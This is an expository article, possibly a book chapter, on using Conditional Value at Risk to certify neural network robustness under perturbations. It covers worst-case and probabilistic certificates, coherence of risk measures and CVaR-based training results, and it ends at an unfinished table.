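# Conditional Value at Risk in the Certification of Neural Network Robustness

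## Robustness certificates and what an average leaves out

A robustness certificate is a proof about how a neural network behaves when its inputs are disturbed, for example by sensor noise or by an attacker who slightly changes the pixels of a photograph. Engineers want such proofs before they trust a network with tasks like steering an aircraft away from a collision. Existing certificates concern the single worst disturbance, the share of disturbances that cause an error, or the average output. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance, is the average over only the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed certified bounds on CVaR for networks with random weights.

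### Perturbations, margins and the failure score

An image classifier with ten classes outputs ten numbers for each image and predicts the class with the highest number. A perturbation is any change to the image, and a robustness requirement must specify which perturbations are allowed. The most common rule lets each pixel move up or down by at most a radius r. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel shift by at most eight steps, which a person would hardly notice. Shifts this small can still change the prediction of an accurate network, and an image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

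The margin is the output for the true class minus the highest output for any wrong class. The failure score h is the margin with its sign reversed:

h = highest wrong-class output − true-class output

An h above 0 is an error, and a larger h is a worse error. Zhang and colleagues apply the score to class probabilities, so it ranges from −1 to 1. It is −1 when the network puts all its probability on the right class and 1 when it puts all of it on one wrong class. The sign convention varies between papers. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the "worst-case margin" is the largest value of this same difference over the allowed perturbations, so a large margin is bad.

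### Testing and certifying

A tester can show that a network is not robust by finding one allowed perturbed image for which h is positive. Failing to find one after many tries is only weak evidence of robustness, because the allowed set contains far more images than anyone can test and the region where h is positive may be tiny.

A search for counterexamples can fail even when they exist, as results from a yearly contest for verification software show. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems with built-in counterexamples that the standard gradient-guided search struggles to find. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 of them. PyRAT, third overall, found 7, and CORA, in sixth place, found none. An engineer who treated a failed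 search as evidence of safety would have been wrong dozens of times. A certificate has to cover every allowed perturbation, including those the search did not try.

### Worst-case certificates

A worst-case certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation causes an error, meaning that the largest value of h over the allowed set is below 0. Computing that value exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers usually bound it instead.

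The standard technique is linear bound propagation. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier first computes the range of possible values for each weighted sum. If the range lies wholly on one side of zero, the ReLU is a straight line there. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the verifier bounds the ReLU above and below with straight lines. It then carries these lines back through the layers to get a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. The minimum of this function over the allowed set is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the proof is complete.

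If the minimum is negative, the network may still be safe, because the lines may be too loose. The better verifiers then branch by picking a neuron and treating negative and non-negative sums as separate cases. This removes the kink from both cases, and the verifier computes the bounds again. A sound method never declares an unsafe network safe, and a complete method also certifies every safe network, given enough time.

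Time is still a constraint, though network size is less of an obstacle than it was. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues also give figures for small networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 57.19% of undisturbed test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.49% at radius 8/255. A similar network classified 83.54% correctly, and 66.04% could be certified at the smaller radius of 2/255. Of 60,000 verification tasks across six networks, 2,994 exceeded the 1,000-second limit, including 14.33% of the tasks for one network.

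Timeouts made up only 1.34% of the tasks for the network at 8/255, so most of the gap between its two accuracy figures must come from images that the network classifies correctly when undisturbed but incorrectly under some allowed perturbation. The certificate doesn't show what fraction of perturbations cause an error, which could be one in ten or one in a billion. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) argues that strict verification can be overly conservative when adversarial examples are rare. This criticism is fair when the disturbance is sensor noise, but it has little force against a determined attacker, who needs only one adversarial example.

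### Probabilistic certificates and PROVEN

A probabilistic certificate is a proof that the probability of an error is at most a stated value. Unlike a worst-case certificate, it requires a distribution from which the perturbations are drawn. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that many applications only require the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between average-case training, which gives accurate but brittle networks, and worst-case training, which gives robust but conservative ones.

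An early method of this kind reused the worst-case machinery almost unchanged. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, took the linear lower bound on the margin that existing verifiers already produce and worked out how it behaves under random noise. In the worst case, every pixel moves by the full radius r in whichever direction hurts, and the harm adds up over all pixels. Random shifts in separate pixels largely cancel. For noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric and never larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives

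P(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−m² / (2r²S))

Here m, which must be positive, is the value of the linear bound at the undisturbed image, and S is the sum of the bound's squared coefficients.

Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If all the coefficients equal a, the worst case uses up 784ra of margin, while about 120ra is enough to cover the noise with probability 99.99%. The gains that Weng and colleagues measured were smaller than this suggests, probably because the linear bounds loosen as the radius grows. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, the radius they could certify rose by 78.9%, from 0.02746 to 0.04912, when the guarantee covered 99.99% of the noise instead of all of it. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 10.6%. Each figure is an average over ten images. The 99.99% is a share of the noise, not a statistical confidence that comes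 from sampling, although Weng and colleagues call it a confidence.

PROVEN is now the baseline for newer methods. It is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to certify a network only because its linear bounds were loose. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) added branching on neurons to remove that weakness. It tested whether networks keep the right answer with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. On an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the new method settled 56.67% of the cases, taking an average of 65 seconds each, while a re-implementation of PROVEN settled 6.67%, taking 0.05 seconds each. In practice the new method estimates some of the probabilities by random sampling, so its certificates have a chance of being false, which is below one in 10,000 for nearly all problems.

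Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. They cut the input space into boxes, use a worst-case verifier to label boxes as safe or unsafe, and add up the probability that the noise assigns to each group. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have only five inputs, the range was 98.47% to 100% after 47 seconds. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, one of the ranges was still 65 percentage points wide. So far, tight guaranteed ranges have been limited to networks with few inputs, and an image has hundreds or thousands.

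Better algorithms will narrow such ranges, but the certificate itself has two limitations. It holds only for the assumed noise distribution, which an attacker need not follow. The error probability also does not reflect the size of each error, so a narrow miss at h = 0.01 adds as much to it as a confident error at h = 0.9.

### Random weights, independent samples and confidence

Input noise is one source of randomness. A Bayesian neural network adds another, because its weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Training multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the likelihood, which measures how well each setting of the weights explains the training data. Rescaling the product gives the posterior distribution. Posterior sampling draws one setting of the weights from this distribution and runs the input through the resulting ordinary network. Repeated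 draws produce a spread of outputs for a single image, and a wide spread is a sign of uncertainty. The usual classification rule averages the class probabilities over the posterior and picks the class with the highest average.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, typically a Gaussian, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates it with a long chain of weight settings. A certificate covers whichever approximation the engineers use.

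For Bayesian neural networks, "probabilistic robustness" can mean something different from what it means for PROVEN. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues) defines it as the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe for every input in a given region. The probability is over the weights, and the input is still worst-case. The method samples boxes of weights, checks each box together with the whole input region by bound propagation, and adds up the posterior probability of the boxes that pass, which gives a lower bound. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) searches the space of weights more effectively and reports bounds up to 40% tighter. Bounds of this type hold regardless of which samples are drawn.

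A statistical approach takes less computation. It draws n cases, computes h for each, and infers something about the cases not drawn. The standard inferences assume that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, but this assumption is easy to violate. Combining each of 100 images with each of 100 weight draws gives 10,000 outputs, but outputs that share an image or a set of weights tend to go wrong together, so they can carry much less information than outputs from 10,000 independently drawn pairs. Successive points in a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain also depend on one another.

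Independent samples can be unrepresentative by chance, so a statistical certificate comes with a failure probability δ, the chance over the random draw of samples that the certified bound is false. Its confidence is 1 − δ. Suppose a network gets 1,000 independent cases right. If its true error rate were 0.46% or higher, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so the result certifies an error rate below 0.46% with 99% confidence. The 0.46% is a limit on the network's error rate, while δ is the 1% chance that the sampling procedure produces a false limit. Reducing δ requires more samples but does not make the network safer.

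### Average certificates and two networks with the same mean

An average certificate bounds the expected output. Wicker and colleagues call their version decision robustness, which requires the output averaged over the posterior to stay within a safe set for every input in a region. They divide the weight space into boxes, find the extreme outputs on each box, and average these extremes, weighted by posterior probability.

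The averaged output is the right quantity to bound for a user who always acts on it. It is a poorer guide when a single sampled network makes the decision, or when the average also includes input noise, since a deployed system receives one noisy input at a time. Zhang and colleagues perturbed MNIST digit images and plotted the resulting failure scores for a Bayesian network that classifies them. A separate cluster appeared at scores between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they changed the contrast, and between about 0.25 and 0.75 when they rotated the images. These clusters are errors, some of them confident, and the mean of the distribution does not show that they are there.

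Two imaginary networks make the problem exact. Both classify the same image under random disturbances. Network A always scores −0.8575. Network B scores −0.95 in 95% of cases, better than A ever does, and +0.9 in the other 5%. A score of +0.9 could mean a probability of 95% on a wrong class and 5% on the right one. The mean for B is

0.95 × (−0.95) + 0.05 × 0.9 = −0.9025 + 0.045 = −0.8575

which is the mean for A.

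| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of h | −0.8575 | −0.8575 |
| Probability of an error | 0 | 5% |
| Largest h | −0.8575 | +0.9 |

An average certificate cannot distinguish the two networks, although B is confidently wrong one time in twenty. A worst-case certificate can, but it would equally reject a network that reaches h = 0.001 once in a billion cases. An error probability also distinguishes them, but B would just meet the 95% threshold from Wang and Tsiotras's experiments. If B's bad score were +0.01 instead of +0.9, its error probability would still be 5%. How can a single number reflect both how often the bad cases occur and how bad they are?

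## How Conditional Value at Risk is defined and what it guarantees

Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which many finance papers call expected shortfall, is the average failure score h over the worst fraction α of cases. It depends on both how often a network fails and how badly. If an engineer chooses α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the highest 5% of scores, and the score at which that 5% begins is the Value at Risk (VaR).

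### Value at Risk and the average beyond it

VaR is a quantile: the smallest score z that at least a share 1 − α of the cases do not exceed.

VaR(α) = min { z : P(h ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

Network B from the previous section scores −0.95 in 95% of cases and +0.9 in the other 5%. Its VaR at α = 0.1 is −0.95, because 95% of the cases score no higher than that and the definition requires only 90%. The VaR would still be −0.95 if the failing cases scored +0.01 instead of +0.9. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, criticise VaR because it marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the losses beyond that point are. Financial regulations already relied on VaR at the time.

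CVaR takes the whole tail into account by averaging VaR over every tail fraction u from 0 to α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

As u grows from 0 to α, VaR(u) moves down through the tail from the highest score to the threshold, and each score counts in proportion to its probability. For network B, VaR(u) is +0.9 while u is below 0.05 and −0.95 from there on, so

CVaR(0.1) = (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−0.95)) / 0.1 = −0.025

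If the failing cases scored only +0.01, the same calculation would give −0.47. The error probability is 5% in both cases, but CVaR distinguishes confident errors from narrow misses.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, derived the integral without assuming a smooth distribution. They also proved that CVaR never falls when α shrinks, because a smaller tail leaves out the milder cases. CVaR is never below VaR at the same α, since it averages scores at least as high as VaR. Conventions differ between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev use α for the quantity written 1 − α here, so their 95% level corresponds to α = 0.05 here, while Acerbi and Tasche treat low values as losses.

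### Why the conditional mean can be wrong

A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean score given that the score exceeds VaR, or E[h | h > VaR(α)]. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give this form for smooth distributions only, and network B shows why the restriction is necessary. At α = 0.1, only the failing cases score above −0.95, so the conditional mean is +0.9. Changing "exceeds" to "is at least" includes every case, because none scores below −0.95, and gives the ordinary mean of −0.8575. The correct value, −0.025, is between the two.

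The shorthand fails because 95% of the probability sits at a single score. The worst 10% of cases should contain all the failures, which make up 5%, and another 5% from the cases at −0.95. A condition on the score can only include all the cases at −0.95 or none of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev solve this by splitting the probability at that score and taking only as much as the tail needs. Their general formula is

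CVaR(α) = λ × VaR(α) + (1 − λ) × E[h | h > VaR(α)]

λ = [P(h ≤ VaR(α)) − (1 − α)] / α

where λ is the share of the tail that sits exactly at VaR. (If no score exceeds VaR, λ is 1 and CVaR equals VaR.) For network B at α = 0.1, λ is (0.95 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0.5, and half of −0.95 plus half of +0.9 is again −0.025.

This complication is common because an empirical distribution, which gives each of n observed samples weight 1/n, consists entirely of such lumps of probability. With 30 samples and α = 0.05, the tail holds 1.5 samples, so the calculation adds the worst score to half of the second worst and divides the sum by 1.5. Acerbi and Tasche avoided the word "conditional" in their definition because CVaR is not, in general, the mean given some event that depends only on the score. They proved that their expected shortfall and CVaR are nevertheless the same quantity.

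### The minimum formula

Uryasev (1999), writing with Rockafellar, introduced a technique for choosing investment portfolios that computes VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time, and noted that it could also serve outside finance. It rests on a formula that requires no sorting:

CVaR(α) = min over t of { t + E[(h − t)+] / α }

Here (h − t)+ is the amount by which the score exceeds t, or zero if it does not. The original proof assumed a continuous distribution, and Rockafellar and Uryasev extended it in 2002 to distributions in which single values can have positive probability.

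Raising the threshold t by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by the same amount times P(h > t)/α, because only the cases above t lose some of their excess. The sum therefore decreases as long as more than a share α of the cases lies above t and increases once less than α does, so its lowest point is at VaR(α). At that point, E[(h − t)+]/α is the excess over VaR averaged across the tail, and adding VaR gives the average score in the tail. Cases tied at VaR have no excess, so the formula handles them without explicitly splitting them.

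For network B at α = 0.1, four thresholds give the following values.

| Threshold t | t + E[(h − t)+]/α |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.425 |
| −0.95 | −0.025 |
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every value in the second column is at least as large as the CVaR. This is useful for certification because the upper bound remains valid even if t is badly chosen, though it may be loose. The expression also reduces a question about the tail to one about the mean of (h − t)+, for which statisticians have many tools. It is convex in t, so a search over t can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't also the global minimum.

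At α = 0.05, the expression takes its minimum value, 0.9, at every threshold t from −0.95 to +0.9, and definitions of VaR differ in which of these thresholds they use. VaR(0.05) is −0.95 under Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition and +0.9 under Pariente and Indelman's, but CVaR(0.05) is 0.9 under both. A VaR estimated from a growing sample would keep jumping between −0.95 and +0.9, whereas the average of the worst 5% of the sample settles at 0.9.

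### How the tail fraction dilutes failures

The two example networks have the same mean, and the tail fraction determines how much their CVaRs differ. Network A scores −0.8575 in every case, so its CVaR is the same at every tail fraction.

| Tail fraction α | Share of B's tail that consists of failures | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.8575 | −0.8575 |
| 0.25 | 20% | −0.8575 | −0.58 |
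| 0.1 | 50% | −0.8575 | −0.025 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −0.8575 | +0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −0.8575 | +0.9 |

At α = 0.25, four fifths of B's tail consists of cases that the network handles very well, which lower the average to −0.58. An engineer who required only a negative CVaR would accept B at this tail fraction, and also at α = 0.1. For any α of at least 0.05, B's CVaR is −0.95 + 0.0925/α, which turns positive once α drops below about 0.097, almost twice B's failure rate. With milder failures the crossing point would be closer to the failure rate, and if the failing cases scored +0.01 it would be just above 0.05. A tail fraction much larger than the failure rate can therefore hide failures, as an average over all cases can. To guarantee a positive CVaR for any network that fails at least 1% of the time, the engineer has to set α at 0.01 or lower.

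At α = 1 the tail contains every case, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest possible score. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR equals this score once α is below the score's probability, which is why the last two rows for B are equal. Noise with a smooth distribution usually gives no single score a positive probability, so CVaR approaches the highest score gradually. If such noise can reach every part of the allowed set, the limit is the same maximum that a worst-case certificate bounds.

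Between the two limits, CVaR tolerates extremely rare failures. If a network scores −0.9 except once in a billion cases, when it scores +0.001, its CVaR at α = 0.05 exceeds −0.9 by about 0.00000002.

Acerbi and Tasche stress that CVaR changes continuously with α, so a slightly different tail fraction cannot make it jump. VaR can jump, as B's does from −0.95 to +0.9 at α = 0.05. CVaR can still change steeply, and B's rises from 0.59 to 0.9 as α falls from 0.06 to 0.05, so a CVaR figure means little without its tail fraction.

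### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Applied to failure scores, they are:

- If one score is no higher than another in every case, its risk is no higher either.
- Adding a constant to a score in every case adds the same constant to its risk.
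- Multiplying a score by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
- The risk of the sum of two scores is no larger than the sum of their separate risks.

The last property is subadditivity. VaR has the first three properties but not this one, as an example from Acerbi and Tasche shows. Suppose that two bonds each default with probability 4%, that they never default together, and that each loses 100 if it defaults. Let α be 0.05. Each bond on its own has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. The two together lose 100 with probability 8%, so their combined VaR is 100. The worst 5% of cases for one bond consists of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% without a loss, so its CVaR is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80.

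| Measure at α = 0.05 | One bond | Two bonds, added separately | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mean loss, given a loss of at least VaR | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 100 |

CVaR stays within the sum of the separate figures, but VaR and the conditional mean do not. Whether the measure is coherent therefore depends on how it treats lumps of probability. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR, with the tail probability split correctly, is coherent for every distribution with a finite mean, as did Rockafellar and Uryasev. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on market risk.

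Subadditivity is of little use for a single classifier with a single score, but it helps when a system combines several networks. If the position error of an aircraft is the sum of errors from two networks, an engineer can bound the CVaR of the total error by adding the CVaR bounds for each network, without knowing whether the two tend to fail together. Adding VaR bounds in the same way could greatly underestimate the VaR of the total error.

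A similar argument applies when a system averages the class probabilities of two classifiers. The failure score of the averaged output is never higher than the average of the two classifiers' scores, because the highest of several averages cannot exceed the average of the highest values. Since CVaR is coherent, the CVaR of the combined classifier is at most the average of the two separate CVaRs.

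The first property on the list matters even for a single network. If a verifier can compute an upper bound on h for each case, for example by linear bound propagation, then the CVaR of those bounds is an upper bound on the CVaR of h. The same is true of VaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev acknowledge that minimising VaR and minimising CVaR lead to equivalent portfolios when losses are normally distributed, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters in that case. But failure scores can be far from normally distributed. The rotated digits of Zhang and colleagues produced a separate cluster of errors, and a quantile can miss such a cluster completely.

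### Changed input mixes

As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recount, Artzner and colleagues and Delbaen showed that a coherent measure, under a technical continuity condition, is always the largest mean over some set of distributions. For CVaR this gives the dual form:

CVaR(α) = max E[w × h], over all weights w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The weight w multiplies the probability of each case, so CVaR is the largest mean score that any reweighting can produce without multiplying any case's probability by more than 1/α. The distributions within this limit form an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution that a guarantee must cover.

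The proof takes two steps. For any permitted weights and any threshold t,

E[w × h] = t + E[w × (h − t)] ≤ t + E[(h − t)+] / α

because w is never negative and never above 1/α. The smallest value of the right-hand side over t is CVaR, by the minimum formula, so no reweighting can produce a larger mean. One reweighting does reach it. It gives weight 1/α to all cases above VaR, a smaller weight to cases exactly at VaR if the tail needs only some of them, and weight zero to the rest.

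Suppose all of B's failures happen on photographs taken at night, which make up 5% of the test images. At α = 0.1, the probability of any case can grow at most tenfold, so night images can rise to 50% of the mix. The mean score would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.95) = −0.025, which is CVaR(0.1). At α = 0.25, the limit is fourfold, so night images can rise to 20% and the mean would be −0.58. An upper bound on CVaR therefore bounds the mean score under every permitted mix, even if the engineer doesn't know which conditions will become more common.

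The guarantee covers only the mean. At α = 0.1, the mean stays slightly below 0 in the worst permitted mix, even though half of B's decisions are then confident errors. To protect the tail as well, the engineer needs a smaller α. If no case's probability more than doubles, a bound on CVaR(0.05) under the old mix also bounds CVaR(0.1) under the new one, because doubling a probability and then multiplying it by 10 gives the factor of 20 that α = 0.05 allows.

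The reweighting also cannot add cases that had zero probability in the original distribution. If the test images included no fog, the dual form gives no guarantee about fog. It also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation of each image, because the attacker can produce a one-in-a-billion perturbation every time, increasing its probability by far more than a factor of 10 or 20.

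### From a negative CVaR to an error probability

If CVaR(α) is below 0, the error probability is below α. Suppose instead that errors (h ≥ 0) had a total probability q of at least α. The dual form would then permit multiplying the probability of each error by 1/q and setting all other probabilities to zero, because 1/q is no larger than 1/α. The resulting mean would be at least 0, since it would average only scores that are at least 0. CVaR is the largest mean the dual form permits, so it would also be at least 0, which contradicts the condition that CVaR(α) is below 0. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it counts ties between the true class and a wrong class as errors.

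The implication also applies to a certified upper bound. If the bound is below 0 and holds with 99% confidence, the engineer can state with the same confidence that the error probability is below α.

How far CVaR lies below 0 gives further information when h comes from class probabilities and so cannot be lower than −1. Let c be the CVaR, with c below 0, and let q again be the probability that h ≥ 0. These cases fill a share q/α of the tail and score at least 0, while the rest of the tail scores at least −1. The average must then be at least −(1 − q/α), which rearranges to

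q ≤ α × (1 + c)

For network B, c is −0.58 at α = 0.25, so its error probability is at most 0.25 × 0.42 = 10.5%. At α = 0.1 the bound is 9.75%. The true error probability is 5%. The larger tail fraction averages the failures with more non-failures, but an engineer who uses the value of CVaR as well as its sign still gets almost the same bound.

The converse is false, since an error probability below α does not guarantee a negative CVaR(α). B errs in only 5% of cases, yet its CVaR at α = 0.06 is +0.59, because five sixths of that tail consists of errors at +0.9 and only one sixth of correct cases at −0.95. If the errors scored +0.01 instead, CVaR(0.06) would be −0.15 and the network would pass. Requiring a negative CVaR is thus stricter than requiring an error probability below α, because a network with rare but severe errors can fail. Where a narrow error does as much harm as a confident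 one, for example because the system acts only on the predicted class, this extra strictness has no benefit, and a direct limit on the error probability is the better requirement.

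## Choosing the failure score and the source of randomness

CVaR adds information beyond the error probability only if the failure score distinguishes between errors. CVaR also depends on what varies from one case to the next, which can be the image, the perturbation, the network's weights or several of these. The same network can pass under one choice of failure score and source of randomness and fail under another, so a certificate has to state both.

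### Right-or-wrong scores

The simplest score is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Its mean is the error probability q, and its CVaR is

CVaR(α) = min(1, q/α)

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, derived this for a finite set of n examples. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, a geometric study of probabilistically robust training, give a short proof from the minimum formula. For this score, the expression to minimise over the threshold t is

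t + [q × (1 − t)+ + (1 − q) × (−t)+] / α

Its graph is made of straight pieces that meet at t = 0 and t = 1. It falls up to t = 0 and rises after t = 1, so the minimum is at one of these two points. The value is q/α at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, and the CVaR is the smaller of the two.

If the failure score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. At α = 0.05, a network with an error rate of 2% has a CVaR of 0.4, and networks with error rates of 6% and 60% both have a CVaR of 1. Among ordinary classifiers, one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, so minimising CVaR gives no improvement over minimising the error rate. Zhai and colleagues call this result very pessimistic for training.

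A margin avoids the collapse because it takes many values. Its average over the tail depends on how severe the errors are and how close the correct answers in the tail came to being wrong. If two networks make no errors and the worst 5% of their margin scores average −0.6 and −0.01, the right-or-wrong CVaR is 0 for both, but the CVaR of the margin is higher for the second network, whose worst answers are barely correct on average.

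### What a margin leaves out

A classifier's raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The experiments on Bayesian networks by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the margin between class probabilities, whereas *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the margin between logits. The two scores always have the same sign, but their CVaRs can have different signs.

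Suppose a two-class network misclassifies 4% of cases, with the wrong logit 4 above the true one, and in the other 96% the wrong logit is 1 below the true one. The class-probability scores are then +0.96 and −0.46, and CVaR(0.1) is 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.46), or about +0.11. Multiplying every logit by 5 changes no prediction, but the scores become +1.00 and −0.99, and CVaR(0.1) drops to −0.19. The network now passes a test it failed before, only because it has become more confident in every prediction, including its errors. The CVaR of the logit margin stays positive, rising from +1 to +5.

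The logit margin has no lower limit, so the bound q ≤ α × (1 + c), which requires scores of at least −1, does not apply. An engineer who prefers class probabilities should set the scaling of the logits before testing and never change it to obtain a pass.

Neither margin measures harm, so a scanner that confidently mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one gets the same score as one that makes the opposite mistake equally confidently. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) addresses this with a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each pair of true and mistaken class. A verifier finds the mistakes it cannot rule out for an image, and the certified cost is the sum of their entries in the matrix. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the idea to classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an image. Its training method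 improved certified robustness against selected costly mistakes by about 20% over the best standard method, with similar overall certified accuracy.

Both works average costs or count costly failures, but a cost can also serve as the failure score in CVaR. If a missed tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, a network with 1% missed tumours and 4% false alarms has a CVaR(0.05) of (1 × 10 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2.8. A network with the two rates swapped has a CVaR(0.05) of 8.2. Both networks have a 5% error rate, so a score that only records right or wrong gives each a CVaR(0.05) of 1. The drawback is that the certificate is only as meaningful as the costs someone chooses.

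### What varies from case to case

Network B fails in 5% of cases, with a score of +0.9, and scores −0.95 in the rest. It might fail on 5% of images whatever the perturbation, or on every image under 5% of the perturbations. The table gives four versions of CVaR at α = 0.1.

| What CVaR is taken over | Fails on 5% of images | Fails on every image under 5% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations of one image, then averaged over images | −0.8575 | −0.025 |
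| Images and random perturbations together | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Images, after averaging each image's score over perturbations | −0.025 | −0.8575 |
| Images, with the worst perturbation of each | −0.025 | +0.9 |

The first version cannot show that a few images always fail, because it treats each image's tail separately and then takes an ordinary average. The third cannot show that every image sometimes fails. Taking CVaR over images and perturbations together detects both problems, and the result is never below that of the first or third version. By the dual form, CVaR is the largest mean that a limited reweighting can produce. The joint version can shift probability both between images and between the perturbations of a single image, while the first allows only shifts within an image and the third only shifts between images.

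CVaR over the random perturbations of one image is still useful when that image matters by itself, for example when a fixed camera always records nearly the same scene, but it gives no information about other images. The joint version is the natural choice for a network that will process many images and face no attacker. The last row is for systems that someone may attack. It scores each image by its worst perturbation, however improbable, and uses the tail fraction only to select the worst images.

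### Training with CVaR over random perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained networks with the first version in the table. For each training image, their algorithm draws random perturbations uniformly from the allowed range and computes the network's loss (a graded measure of error) on each one. It moves the threshold t of the minimum formula towards its best value in a few small steps, then changes the network to reduce the average excess over t. Perturbations with a loss below t do not affect that change.

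Robey and colleagues compared this with standard training and with adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack. The attack in their tests was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Their main measure was the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99 of 100 random perturbations. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255:

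| Training | Undisturbed images | PGD attack | At least 99 of 100 random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Best adversarial method (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

On random noise, CVaR training was 5.65 percentage points ahead of the best alternative, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The lead was smaller on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers (1.82 points), and on MNIST (0.2 points). These figures are estimates and do not certify robustness. An image with a true error rate of 2% would pass the test of 100 perturbations about 40% of the time.

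The CVaR-trained network was no better than the standard one against an attacker. Because of the geometry of high-dimensional space, a network can become robust to random noise with little loss of accuracy, but this gives it little protection against attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius r in that many dimensions, only about 1% of them move the image further than 0.042r in any given direction. A flat decision boundary 0.05r from the image therefore satisfies the 99% requirement, but an attacker can easily cross it by moving the full distance r in the right direction. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simple model with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier. As the dimension grows, the accuracy lost to the requirement vanishes for any fixed tail fraction above 0, but not for a tail fraction of 0.

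Later work was less favourable. Bungert and colleagues used the same code and hyperparameters to train CIFAR-10 networks with tail fractions from 0.01 to 0.5. On the same 99% measure, the original method scored between 69.96% and 81.57%, with the lowest score at the smallest tail fraction. They also found a flaw in the objective. Uniform noise gives the undisturbed image a probability of zero, so the objective does not penalise a network for misclassifying that image if it classifies nearly all the perturbed versions correctly. Such images occur in CIFAR-10. They proposed using the larger of the undisturbed image's loss and the CVaR, but found no strong evidence that this made such images rarer. Certificates over random perturbations have the same flaw, which an engineer can fix by checking the undisturbed image separately.

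In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the original code had counted images that the network misclassifies even without noise. They restricted the 99% measure to images the network initially gets right and concluded that adversarial training usually beats CVaR training even on random noise. That conclusion depends on which images are counted. Multiplying their figures by each network's ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly without noise and that are robust to 99% of the noise. The table shows this share for one CIFAR-10 architecture at radius 0.03, which is close to 8/255.

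| Training | Undisturbed images | 99% measure, initially correct images only | 99% measure, all images | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
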